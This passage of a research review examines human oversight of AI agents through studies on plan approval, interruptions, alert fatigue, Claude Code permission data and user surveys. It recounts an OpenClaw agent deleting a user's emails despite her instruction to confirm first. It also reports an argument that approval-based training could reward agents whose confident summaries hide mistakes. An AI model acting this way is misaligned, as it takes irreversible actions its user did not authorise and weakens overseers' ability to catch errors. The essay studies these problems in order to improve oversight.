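Researchers analysed results from 248 online participants who used an agent for six simulated errands, such as paying off a credit card, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, first wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and some could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan and the execution to produce the right result. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a correct plan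 or distrusted a flawed one, and judged trust in the execution the same way.

Taking part made no difference to calibration. In all four groups, people's trust was calibrated for about half of the plans (50–51%) and about two-thirds of the executions (64–66%). Taking part also didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted the agent, but it made the work more demanding, and people who could edit plans reported more frustration.

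The figure of about half came from people trusting nearly all of the agent's original plans, not from guessing. Those plans were correct for three errands and flawed for the other three. Depending on the errand and the group, 75–97% of people were right about the plans that began correct, and only 3–27% were right about the plans that began flawed. A plan is meant to help people spot mistakes before they do damage, but these plans looked plausible enough to reassure people.

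Inattention doesn't fully explain this. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and most of the people who could correct individual steps did so. But they often intervened in the wrong places. The three plans that were correct to begin with fell from an average quality of 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. In the simplest task, setting an alarm, the agent succeeded 89–95% of the time with its own plan and 75–82% of the time when people could edit it.

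People did help correct some mistakes. For the trip to Japan, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Its success rate was 3–6% when it worked alone and 22–23% when people could correct each step. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody got the right result when they couldn't edit the plan, and only 10–13% did even when they could.

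GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than the models behind current agents, so the success rates mean little today. Users may still misplace their trust, because a better model's flawed plans probably look at least as convincing and users see fewer of them. People might study a plan more carefully if their own money were at stake than for the five pence bonus that He and colleagues paid for each good plan or correct result. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that approval of a plan works as a safeguard just because people engage with the plan.

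### Showing the decisions an agent made without asking

People find it hard to question the choices in an agent's plan, perhaps because the plan presents them as settled. Two experiments from late 2026 instead showed people which choices the agent had made for them, though the agent didn't stop to ask in either experiment.

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a study by Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 people who use agents in their daily work. Ten said they often watched the agent for errors or wrong assumptions, and one had caught it looking in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like a waste of time, and most of what the agent displayed about its reasoning was hard to follow. One person without a technical background could not evaluate the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it." In Lee and See's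 terms, this is better described as reliance than trust, because it rests on no evidence about the agent.

Eleven of the 12 had also switched to other work while they waited. But in the experiment that followed, six of 16 participants said they had to interrupt a side task to check whether the agent had stalled or needed them. Bailey and Konstan suspected that people who expect an interruption hold back some attention for it. If so, an agent that might stop at any moment disrupts people's other work even if it never stops.

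Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a panel next to the agent's chat. While the agent works, the panel lists decisions the agent has made about matters the user left open, along with ideas the user might want to explore. For example, it might point out the formula the agent chose to calculate the number of dishes for a shared dinner. Users can ask the panel questions, but it can't change the agent's work or send the agent instructions by itself.

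The 16 participants made either short videos or small web applications, once with Sidecar and once without it. The agent typically took a little over a minute to respond. Participants spent 35% of that waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. With Sidecar, their median rating of how far they considered alternatives they would not otherwise have thought of rose from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale, and they felt more involved in what the agent was doing. Six participants noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. But their rating of mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5.

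Some of that effort went into decisions people didn't want to make. A designer without a coding background saw questions about an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent, and would have preferred to hear about spacing and fonts. A permission prompt can have the same problem when it requires a judgment the user isn't equipped to make.

It is unclear how much the list of decisions contributed, because Sidecar also offered ideas and a place to chat. The researchers did not measure whether people overlooked fewer bad decisions or produced better work. Everyone used the panel in a single session with nothing at stake, and five said its novelty was one reason they were interested.

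In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how far people defer to an agent's choices. In their example, a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for a school trip. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and reports the residents' price. The teacher confirms this price on the website, but some of the children live elsewhere, so the school has to pay a surcharge on the day. The teacher could not have found an error by checking the agent's steps, and needed instead to know that residence affected the price.

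The researchers, from the University of Washington, tested this problem with data analysis, where reasonable analysts can reach different results from the same data. They used two questions, one of which was whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. For each question they had nine defensible analyses, with results that ranged from positive to negative. The 48 participants, who knew some statistics, estimated the answer, looked at results the researchers described as AI-generated, and then estimated it again. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other they saw either three analyses or all nine, along with the choices that distinguished them.

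The researchers measured deference by how far people moved from their first estimate towards the extreme result. Someone who began at 0, saw a result of 10 and finished at 6 gave it a weight of 0.6. When people saw several analyses, they gave the extreme result about 0.28 less weight, and their final estimates were closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent more than two minutes longer on the results and found the task harder. Even so, two-thirds preferred to see the alternatives. Showing nine analyses seemed to add little to showing three, though the groups were too small to be sure.

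Anyone who sees several conflicting results should give less weight to each one, so the lower weight doesn't prove that people had become more careful. The experiment also can't show that people became more accurate, because these questions have no single correct answer. Its more useful finding may be that people rarely thought of alternatives by themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different way to do the analysis. Users who are free to question an agent's choices will seldom do so if they can't see the other options.

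Both displays avoid an interruption by letting the agent continue, but they still depend on people reading them. The participants had the information in front of them and little else to do. A developer who has gone back to email might ignore a list of decisions, just as busy men in the experiment by Dorneich and colleagues left low-priority messages unread on a screen they were already using. The displays also help little when an action is irreversible. A developer who learns afterwards that the agent deleted the test data can no longer choose to keep it, so the agent would still have to stop and ask before deleting the folder.

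## Records of interruptions, warnings and AI agents in everyday use

Most experiments on interruptions and AI agents lasted an hour or two, and participants had little to lose if something went wrong. Records of ordinary work cover weeks or months of real projects. But the people in them usually chose how to work and which prompts to switch off, so it is hard to tell what caused what.

### Interruptions in an office

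In *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) observed 24 managers, analysts and software developers at a company that provided IT and accounting services. A researcher followed each person for about three days and timed every phone call, document and conversation to the second. The researchers then grouped these events by project or purpose, such as fixing a problem with a client's application.

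People spent an average of 11 minutes on one project before they moved to another, and 57% of these stretches ended in an interruption. People interrupted themselves in about half of these cases (52%), often for something personal. Many of the interruptions in a user's day would therefore remain even if an agent never asked a question.

Mark and colleagues counted only interruptions that drew someone to a different project, because those were the ones people found disruptive. People often welcomed interruptions about the work they were already doing, which one manager called "interactions". A coding agent's question could be an interaction for a developer who is following the agent's work but a disruption for one who has switched to email.

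People who sat next to their teammates had more of their work interrupted than people who sat apart (63% against 49%), but they worked about two minutes longer at a stretch. They could hear when a neighbour was busy or had just finished a phone call, and they often waited for a natural break before interrupting. An agent would need some other way to notice such breaks.

### Where the "23 minutes" come from

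Popular articles often give 23 minutes as the time it takes to recover from an interruption. The exact figure, 23 minutes and 15 seconds, comes from a set of 36 people, larger than the one in the 2005 paper, where the corresponding average is 25 minutes and 26 seconds. Mark (2008) gave the 23-minute figure in a set of slides, *The Challenges of Multitasking*, and also in an interview with Gallup. It doesn't measure focus, although UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, a short notice about an article in *Forbes*, gives over 23 minutes as the time needed to "fully regain focus".

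Both averages measure how long people took to return to an interrupted task, counting only tasks they resumed the same day. In between, they usually worked on about two other projects, which at 11 minutes each account for nearly all of the delay. The standard deviation in the 2005 data was 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so a few very long gaps seem to have raised the average, and the typical gap was probably much shorter.

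Multiplying 23 minutes by twenty permission prompts a day would give a loss of more than seven and a half hours per developer. The laboratory figures of a few seconds understate the total loss because they cover only the first step back into the task. Some of the office workers repeated work after an interruption. One said, "I forget what I was testing and I might retest the same thing."

For AI agents, the detour itself may matter more than its average length. A prompt that takes ten seconds to answer can still keep a developer from an email for half an hour if the developer looks at two other things before returning to it.

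### A week without email alerts

Iqbal and Horvitz (2010), in *Notifications and Awareness*, studied what happens when people turn off the small pop-ups that announce new email. For two weeks, software recorded which programs 20 Microsoft employees used. The employees kept the pop-ups on for the first week and turned them off for the second.

With the pop-ups on, people got about three an hour. Four people never reacted to one within a minute, and the other 16 switched to their email because of a pop-up about a quarter of the time. People often decided from the sender's name and subject line that a message could wait. An agent's prompt could similarly include enough detail for the user to judge whether to deal with it now.

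Turning the pop-ups off had no clear effect on the time people spent on email or on their main work. They opened their email an average of 19 times an hour instead of 22, a difference that could be due to chance. However, 12 people opened it less often, by an average of 41%, and eight opened it more often, by an average of 131%. Iqbal and Horvitz suggest that the first group found it easier to concentrate, while the second made up for the missing alerts by checking for themselves.

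Part of this split is probably ordinary variation, because anyone's email use changes from week to week and the researchers grouped people by whether theirs had gone up or down. But people also noticed a change. In a survey afterwards, seven of 18 thought they had checked their email more and six thought they had checked it less.

Of those 18 people, 17 wanted the pop-ups back, including at least one who believed they were more productive without them. People may accept interruptions they know are disruptive because they dislike not knowing what is going on. An agent that stops asking questions could cause the same unease. Some users would do other work, while others would check on the agent every few minutes, as several people did in the experiment by Pu, Cai and colleagues.

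### Moments that seem convenient

In laboratory experiments, people resumed a task faster when an interruption came at a breakpoint. Tanaka, Taatgen and colleagues (2014), in *Resumption Lag at Interruptible Timing might not be short in Actual Environment*, looked for the same effect among 16 office workers doing their usual jobs. For 14 days, a window occasionally opened on each person's computer for them to rate, from 1 to 5, how interruptible they were for a five-minute conversation. The window opened either when they switched programs, which the researchers treated as a breakpoint, or after they had used one program for more than five minutes.

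The breakpoint effect held up. People took an average of 3.8 seconds to resume work when the window had opened at a switch and 4.6 seconds when it had opened while they were using a program. But they resumed more slowly after interruptions at moments they had rated as more convenient, averaging 3.8 seconds at the lowest rating and 4.3 to 4.5 seconds at the two highest.

Tanaka and colleagues suspect that people who didn't want to be disturbed were concentrating hard and hurried back, while people who didn't mind had no reason to hurry. If so, resumption lag in a real office depends on motivation as well as memory. A company that timed its agent's interruptions to get users back to work fastest might interrupt them when they were busiest.

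Switching programs was also a poor sign that someone was free. The average rating was 3.1 at a switch and 2.9 at other times, and people gave the lowest possible rating at 23% of switches. For example, a developer who moves from the code editor to a web browser may be looking for the answer to a problem they still have in mind.

### Warnings in hospitals and web browsers

Hospitals and browser makers have studied responses to frequent warnings for much longer than the makers of AI agents have. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can usually override the warning. In their review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode 49–96% of such alerts. A later review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician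 Order Entry* (Poly and colleagues, 2020), gives almost the same range, 46–96%.

Many of these overrides are correct. *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients* (Nanji et al., 2018) reports that experts judged about 60% of a sample of overrides appropriate. The share was 98% for alerts about duplicate drugs but only 2% for alerts that recommended a different drug because of a patient's kidney function. An overall override rate hides this difference, and an overall approval rate for an agent's prompts could hide a similar one. For example, users might be right to approve nearly every request to run a test but wrong to approve many requests to delete something.

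Repetition seems to reduce people's response to alerts more than the passage of time does. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept one, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. If this applies to AI agents, people may tire of prompts that repeat a question they have already answered, but not become indifferent to prompts in general.

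People heed browser warnings more often than their reputation suggests. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious websites and a quarter of Chrome's. They also clicked through 33% of Firefox's warnings that a connection might not be secure and 70% of Chrome's. Such a large gap suggests that the design of the warnings matters, although the two browsers' users may also have differed.

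Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning and tested it on real users. Felt and colleagues (2015) report in *Improving SSL Warnings* that nearly 30% more of all users then chose the safe option. The new design made that option prominent and the risky one harder to find. People still didn't understand the warning well, so the redesign hadn't made them better judges of the risk. An agent's prompt could use the same method to make people refuse more often, but they might then refuse harmless actions as well.

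In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had seen a browser warning. No single problem, including habit, explained most of the decisions to continue. Some people had their own reasons to trust the site. High approval rates for an agent's prompts may likewise have several causes, and fatigue is not necessarily the main one.

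### Unasked suggestions in a code editor

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied the timing of AI suggestions in professional developers' own projects. They added a feature to Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, that offered to improve the quality of the code. It made an offer at one of three points:

- after the developer gave the AI an unclear instruction
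- after the developer declined an edit that the AI had proposed
- after the developer committed code, which means recording a finished set of changes in the project's history

Developers could open, dismiss or ignore each suggestion. Over five working days, the feature offered suggestions 229 times on 18 computers, and 15 developers completed the surveys.

Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that followed a commit, 46% of the 35 that followed an unclear instruction and 31% of the 39 that followed a declined edit. They dismissed 62% of the offers after declined edits, a figure Kuo and colleagues present as typical of interruptions in the middle of a task. But they dismissed only 23% of the offers after unclear instructions, which also came mid-task.

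The results agree with the laboratory finding that people prefer interruptions at breakpoints, but they are weaker evidence for it than they first appear. The difference between 52% and 46% could easily be due to chance. Offers after a declined edit were less popular, but the developers who received them had just turned down the AI's help. One participant said these offers felt "like advertisement". Only the offers after a commit were to review finished work, so the offers differed in content as well as timing.

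Developers also responded faster to code the AI suggested unprompted than to code they had requested (45 seconds against 101). Kuo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. Another likely reason is that developers could apply more of the unprompted suggestions with a click, whereas 42% of the requested ones were examples they had to adapt.

In the surveys, two-thirds of the 15 developers thought the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% considered them reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. Developers can reasonably use suggestions they don't fully trust if the suggestions are easy to check and opening one doesn't commit them to anything. Approving an agent's deletion does commit the user, so people might be more hesitant to use an agent they didn't trust.

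The rate at which developers opened suggestions stayed stable over the five days, but the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to eight. The developers who found the feature annoying may have been the first to stop using it, so the stable rate doesn't rule out that developers tired of the suggestions.

### What people do as they get used to Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and other agents that run on the company's models. When Anthropic published it in February, Claude Code still asked users to approve each action by default, but they could let it run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in over 40%.

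Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic measured interruptions per turn, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. People with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

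Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of a million stops and interruptions by reason. The five most common reasons on each side were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
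| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

The model initiated these stops, whereas the program issues permission prompts by rule. Only about one in nine was a request for approval. Nearly half were questions about which approach to take or what the user's request meant. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, questions of that kind made people less careful about the result, so users whom an agent consults frequently may not be checking its work.

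Users' interruptions are also an imperfect sign of oversight, because many have little to do with finding mistakes. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, only about 3% of their turns (32% of 9%) include an interruption to correct the agent or give it missing information. For new users, the figure would be under 2%.

### Twice as often as what?

Accounts of Anthropic's data differ on one often-repeated claim. The main text of the post states that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The summary at the top, which Kostov reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, states instead that on the most complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

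According to Cosmic, a software company, Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1%, a ratio of 2.3. Claude asks more questions as tasks become more complex, which Anthropic considers a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Complex tasks also leave more decisions open, so even an agent that was bad at choosing when to ask would probably ask more questions on them.

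### What a 97% approval rate leaves out

Users approved 97% of permission prompts in Anthropic's August 2026 figures, compared with 93% in its earlier post. The rate could have risen because users became less careful, the agent improved, or the prompts covered different things.

The last possibility is serious because users can decide which prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule to let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had switched off prompts, either altogether or for such commands, and a quarter of sessions started with permission checks switched off.

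The approval rate therefore describes only the prompts that people had not switched off. People who found prompts most tiresome may hardly be counted in it, because they no longer get any. Oversight was much weaker than even a 97% approval rate suggests when measured by how many actions a person looks at before the actions run.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that the same users are willing to disagree with the agent. Users may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they caught a mistake. In a June 2026 report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the work. People may consider the plan their responsibility and the individual commands the agent's. If so, they would read plans more carefully than prompts even if they had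 never tired of prompts.

The difference also doesn't show that people are good at reviewing plans. In the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, people edited plans readily but accepted most of the flawed ones.

### Active monitoring or fading attention

In its February post, Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly holds that oversight changes form with experience and does not disappear. On this basis, Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

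Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automatic system does, the less its operators practise and the less prepared they are when it fails. A developer who no longer writes code loses some of the skill needed to spot a bad change, and one who has approved hundreds of good changes has little reason to expect a bad one.

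Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Companies may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions to earn more of them. If tired users approve whatever summaries sound confident and are easy to skim, training would favour agents that write them, making mistakes even harder to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to settle into good habits. They accept that clearer explanations help, but don't think they would solve the problem, because a tired person may not read them and a wrong explanation can mislead. They therefore also want employers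 to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them practise without AI.

Their evidence that people who oversee agents lose ability lastingly is still indirect. Much of it comes from developers' own accounts, older kinds of automation and other uses of AI, such as essay writing. They cite Ancker and colleagues on alert fatigue, but that study found fatigue from repeated alerts, not a steady decline over months. The drop in refusals among Anthropic's 1,053 testers occurred within single sessions and might have reversed after a night's sleep.

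The evidence for active monitoring has a different weakness, because it measures only how active users are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people who oversaw an AI agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A user who interrupts an agent in 9% of turns could also be monitoring it actively with little effect.

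Both accounts could be partly right, since a person can stop reading permission prompts and still monitor the job as a whole. That person might quickly notice that an agent is rewriting the wrong part of a program, but approve a command that deletes the only copy of the test data. Anthropic treats the high approval rate as a sign of habit and the interruptions as a sign of monitoring.

### Why usage records cannot settle the dispute

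Usage records don't include mistakes that nobody noticed. Suppose two groups of developers each get 1,000 prompts and approve 970. In the first group, the agent proposed 30 harmful actions and the developers refused all of them. In the second, it proposed 90, and the developers refused 30 and approved 60. Both groups have a 97% approval rate, but the second caught only a third of the harmful actions.

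Another problem with comparing new and experienced users is that they may be different kinds of people. Anthropic's figures on experience cover only people who had signed up since September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the post appeared in February, someone had to start about five a day, which most new users probably never do.

The average rate of automatic approval could double without anyone changing their habits, if the users who rely on it most are also more likely to keep using the agent. For example, 100 new users might include 25 enthusiasts who let the agent run without approval in half of their sessions and 75 others who do so in a tenth, for an average of 20%. If 15 of the enthusiasts and only five of the others continue to 750 sessions, the average among those 20 is 40%.

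Interruptions per turn are difficult to compare for a similar reason. A user who approves actions one at a time can correct the agent at a prompt and may not need to interrupt it. Longer turns also leave more time to interrupt. A user who interrupts 5% of 45-second turns does so four times per hour of the agent's work. If an experienced user interrupts 9% of 90-second turns, that is 3.6 times per hour, which is slightly less often even though the rate per turn is nearly double.

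The agent and its tasks also change. Anthropic's own employees intervened in their Claude Code sessions an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The employees may have paid less attention or had less to correct. Anthropic acknowledges that, among users in general, experienced people may bring harder tasks that need more intervention.

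Anthropic compared harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live system, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode may well be safer, but people don't choose between the two at random. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the technology company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks every action by hand when working on live systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even when manual review works just as well, because people do their most dangerous work in them.

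The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the rate of harm there would look lower than it was.

Random assignment would remove many of these differences. A company could prompt some users for every action, some only for risky ones and some not at all, much as Google tested its new browser warning on real users. The groups would be alike, on average, in experience, carefulness and the danger of their work. The company would also need to plant known errors to see what people miss. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, but warn that an employer could misuse the results to rate its staff.

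Such an experiment would have to run for months, because it may take long use for attention to fade or for skill at monitoring to grow. The company could then plant the same errors in the same kind of prompt for every group. If people who had approved every action for six months caught fewer errors than people who had rarely seen a prompt, the prompts themselves would have caused the difference. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight still consists of controlled studies of artificial tasks or purely conceptual arguments.

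## What users say they want, and what single cases show

Usage records show which prompts people approve and which they switch off, but not what they would have preferred. When researchers and polling companies ask, many people say an agent should check with them before it acts. Their answers depend heavily on the action they have in mind and the question's wording.

### Twenty students and one email

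Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied students at Virginia Tech who knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. Of the 64 students who answered a screening survey, 42% were comfortable sharing control with an automated system and only 6% preferred to delegate fully. The researchers then had 20 of them, all studying computer science, use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The five tasks differed in how private the material was, how much an error would matter and whether the action could be undone. The students rated each task from 1 to 5.

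| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
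| Pick the final version of an assignment | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email was the exception. OpenClaw sent it without showing it to anyone, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for this reaction to an agent that does the job competently but takes a step the user would not have authorised.

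The agent was already authorised to send the email in one sense, because sending it was part of the task. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. Students apparently wanted to give their consent again just before the email was sent, when they could see what they were consenting to. An agent can therefore disappoint its user even when it follows instructions exactly.

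Poor output may also explain part of the drop in trust, since the email got the lowest rating for success. The researchers inferred regret from written comments rather than measuring it directly. A cleaner test would give two groups the same email and show only one group a preview.

Pochampally and colleagues argue that students objected because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone don't produce this reaction. Their evidence is the assignment task, which had the highest stakes but the lowest demand for a question. But in that task the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before submitting anything. The email was the only task in which the agent's action affected another person, so the study can't separate irreversibility from visibility, as the researchers acknowledge. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order.

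Students wanted much more say over the email than over the other tasks. But their ratings of how much supervision the agent needed and how much they wanted to check the result did not differ reliably between tasks. With only 20 people, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, they seem to have wanted the final word more than extra checking.

### What people tell pollsters

The largest recent survey to ask about approval for agents in general seems to be a Censuswide poll of 2,000 UK adults. According to InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026), 27% preferred an agent that prepares an action and waits for approval. Another 23% would let it do routine tasks alone but wanted to authorise the more important steps, and 34% would give it no control at all. The headline combines these three groups into the 84% it describes as unwilling to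 hand over significant control. Half of all respondents would accept an agent as long as it paused, and they disagreed mainly about how often it should.

Larger surveys have asked different questions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than a tenth of 5,154 US adults would let AI make the final decision on matters such as loans or parole. But the people affected by those decisions may not be the ones using the AI. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) found that 56–74% of 4,073 Americans would be uncomfortable with each of five uses of agents in finance. That finding doesn't show whether a permission prompt would relieve their discomfort.

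Surveys about shopping show how much wording matters. In a survey of more than 2,000 US consumers reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), 69% would let AI buy something without approving the individual purchase. In a February 2026 Ipsos survey cited by Practical Ecommerce, only 27% of Gen Z respondents, and 4% of Gen X and younger Boomers, would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval. Many people could reasonably say yes to the first and no to the second, because "something" could be the usual washing powder, whereas "choose" suggests that the agent decides what to get.

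Many people say they want to be asked, even about small jobs. In *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*, Laguilles (2026) reports that half of 1,442 Australians would not let an agent do any of ten common tasks without checking first. Adding items to a shopping list was the most acceptable task, and 25% would allow it. But only 26% would consider using a personal agent, so many of these answers came from people who may never see a permission prompt.

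People seldom bring up approval when nobody suggests it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) gave 289 US adults nine everyday scenarios each and asked those who wanted some automation how the AI should do the task. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved a right such as review, approval or the final decision, while 48% asked the AI to do the task or produce the result itself. Some people probably assumed they would have the final say, but people are still likely to ask for approval more often when a survey lists "ask me first" as an option than when they answer unprompted.

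People may also want the agent to prepare work without interrupting them. In the study by Oh and colleagues, participants often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted help that the agent prepared during their time off, even when the result needed correction.

### Clippy and the research behind it

Microsoft's Office Assistant, which arrived with Office 97 and which most users knew as an animated paperclip called Clippy, is the best-known example of software that interrupted too much. If someone began a document with "Dear", it might offer to help write a letter, even if that person had already written hundreds.

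The assistant grew out of Lumière, a Microsoft Research project led by Eric Horvitz, who later built LookOut. *The Lumière Project* (1998) describes how the work began, with experts watching people struggle with a spreadsheet and sending them advice from another room. Even the experts found it hard to tell what people were trying to do, and people tended to take bad advice seriously, which led them further astray. The Lumière prototype therefore used a person's recent actions, the state of the document and a profile of the person's skills to estimate the probability that they needed help. It offered help unasked only if that probability passed a threshold that the user could adjust.

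Microsoft put only part of this into Office. When a user asked for help, the released assistant used probabilities to work out what might be relevant, but it kept no lasting profile of the user's skills and considered only the most recent actions. It used simple rules to time the character's uninvited tips, leaving out the calculation meant to prevent needless interruptions. Microsoft switched the assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

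Clippy's failure shows that a friendly character doesn't make up for unwanted interruptions, which fits Guyton's finding that polite wording left trust unchanged. It is much weaker evidence about what went wrong, because people could have disliked the timing, the repetition, the quality of the tips or the character itself, and Microsoft changed all of these at once when it removed the assistant.

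Clippy's failure also doesn't prove that Lumière's approach would have worked. A better estimate of who needs help would still have been wrong at times, and Microsoft never gave the full prototype to millions of people. Nor does Clippy's failure show that users reject software that takes the initiative. Word's spelling checker also acts without being asked, but writers can ignore a red underline until they have finished the sentence.

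Clippy is also better evidence about how people react to unsolicited suggestions, which they can safely ignore, than about whether they will tolerate a permission prompt before a deletion.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. The Fortune article *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox before using it on her real one, which was much larger. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. She called the incident a "rookie mistake".

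According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well on the test inbox for weeks. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports her explanation that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a long session to fit its limited working memory. The instruction to wait may have been lost in the process.

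The agent's own account seems to contradict this. When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, it said yes and admitted violating it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). But her question would have reminded it of the rule, so the reply is poor evidence of what the agent had in memory while it was deleting.

Accounts also differ on the damage. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the deletion was irreversible. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page lists the event as an attempt to delete emails. Less than two weeks later, a speaker at a technology conference in Barcelona said the agent had deleted her entire inbox.

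The agent clearly should have paused. Yue had already decided that she wanted to be asked, so guessing had no benefit, and waiting would have delayed only some tidying. But the case doesn't show that a pause would have saved the emails. If the agent had listed 200 messages and asked for approval, Yue might have read the list carefully, or she might have glanced at the first ten and agreed.

The case does show the weakness of a pause that depends on the agent retaining an instruction. If the email program had blocked every deletion until Yue confirmed it, losing the instruction would not have mattered. Her weeks of testing on a small inbox were a sensible way to build trust, but they could not reveal a fault that appeared only with a large one.

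### Both errors in a taxonomy of failures

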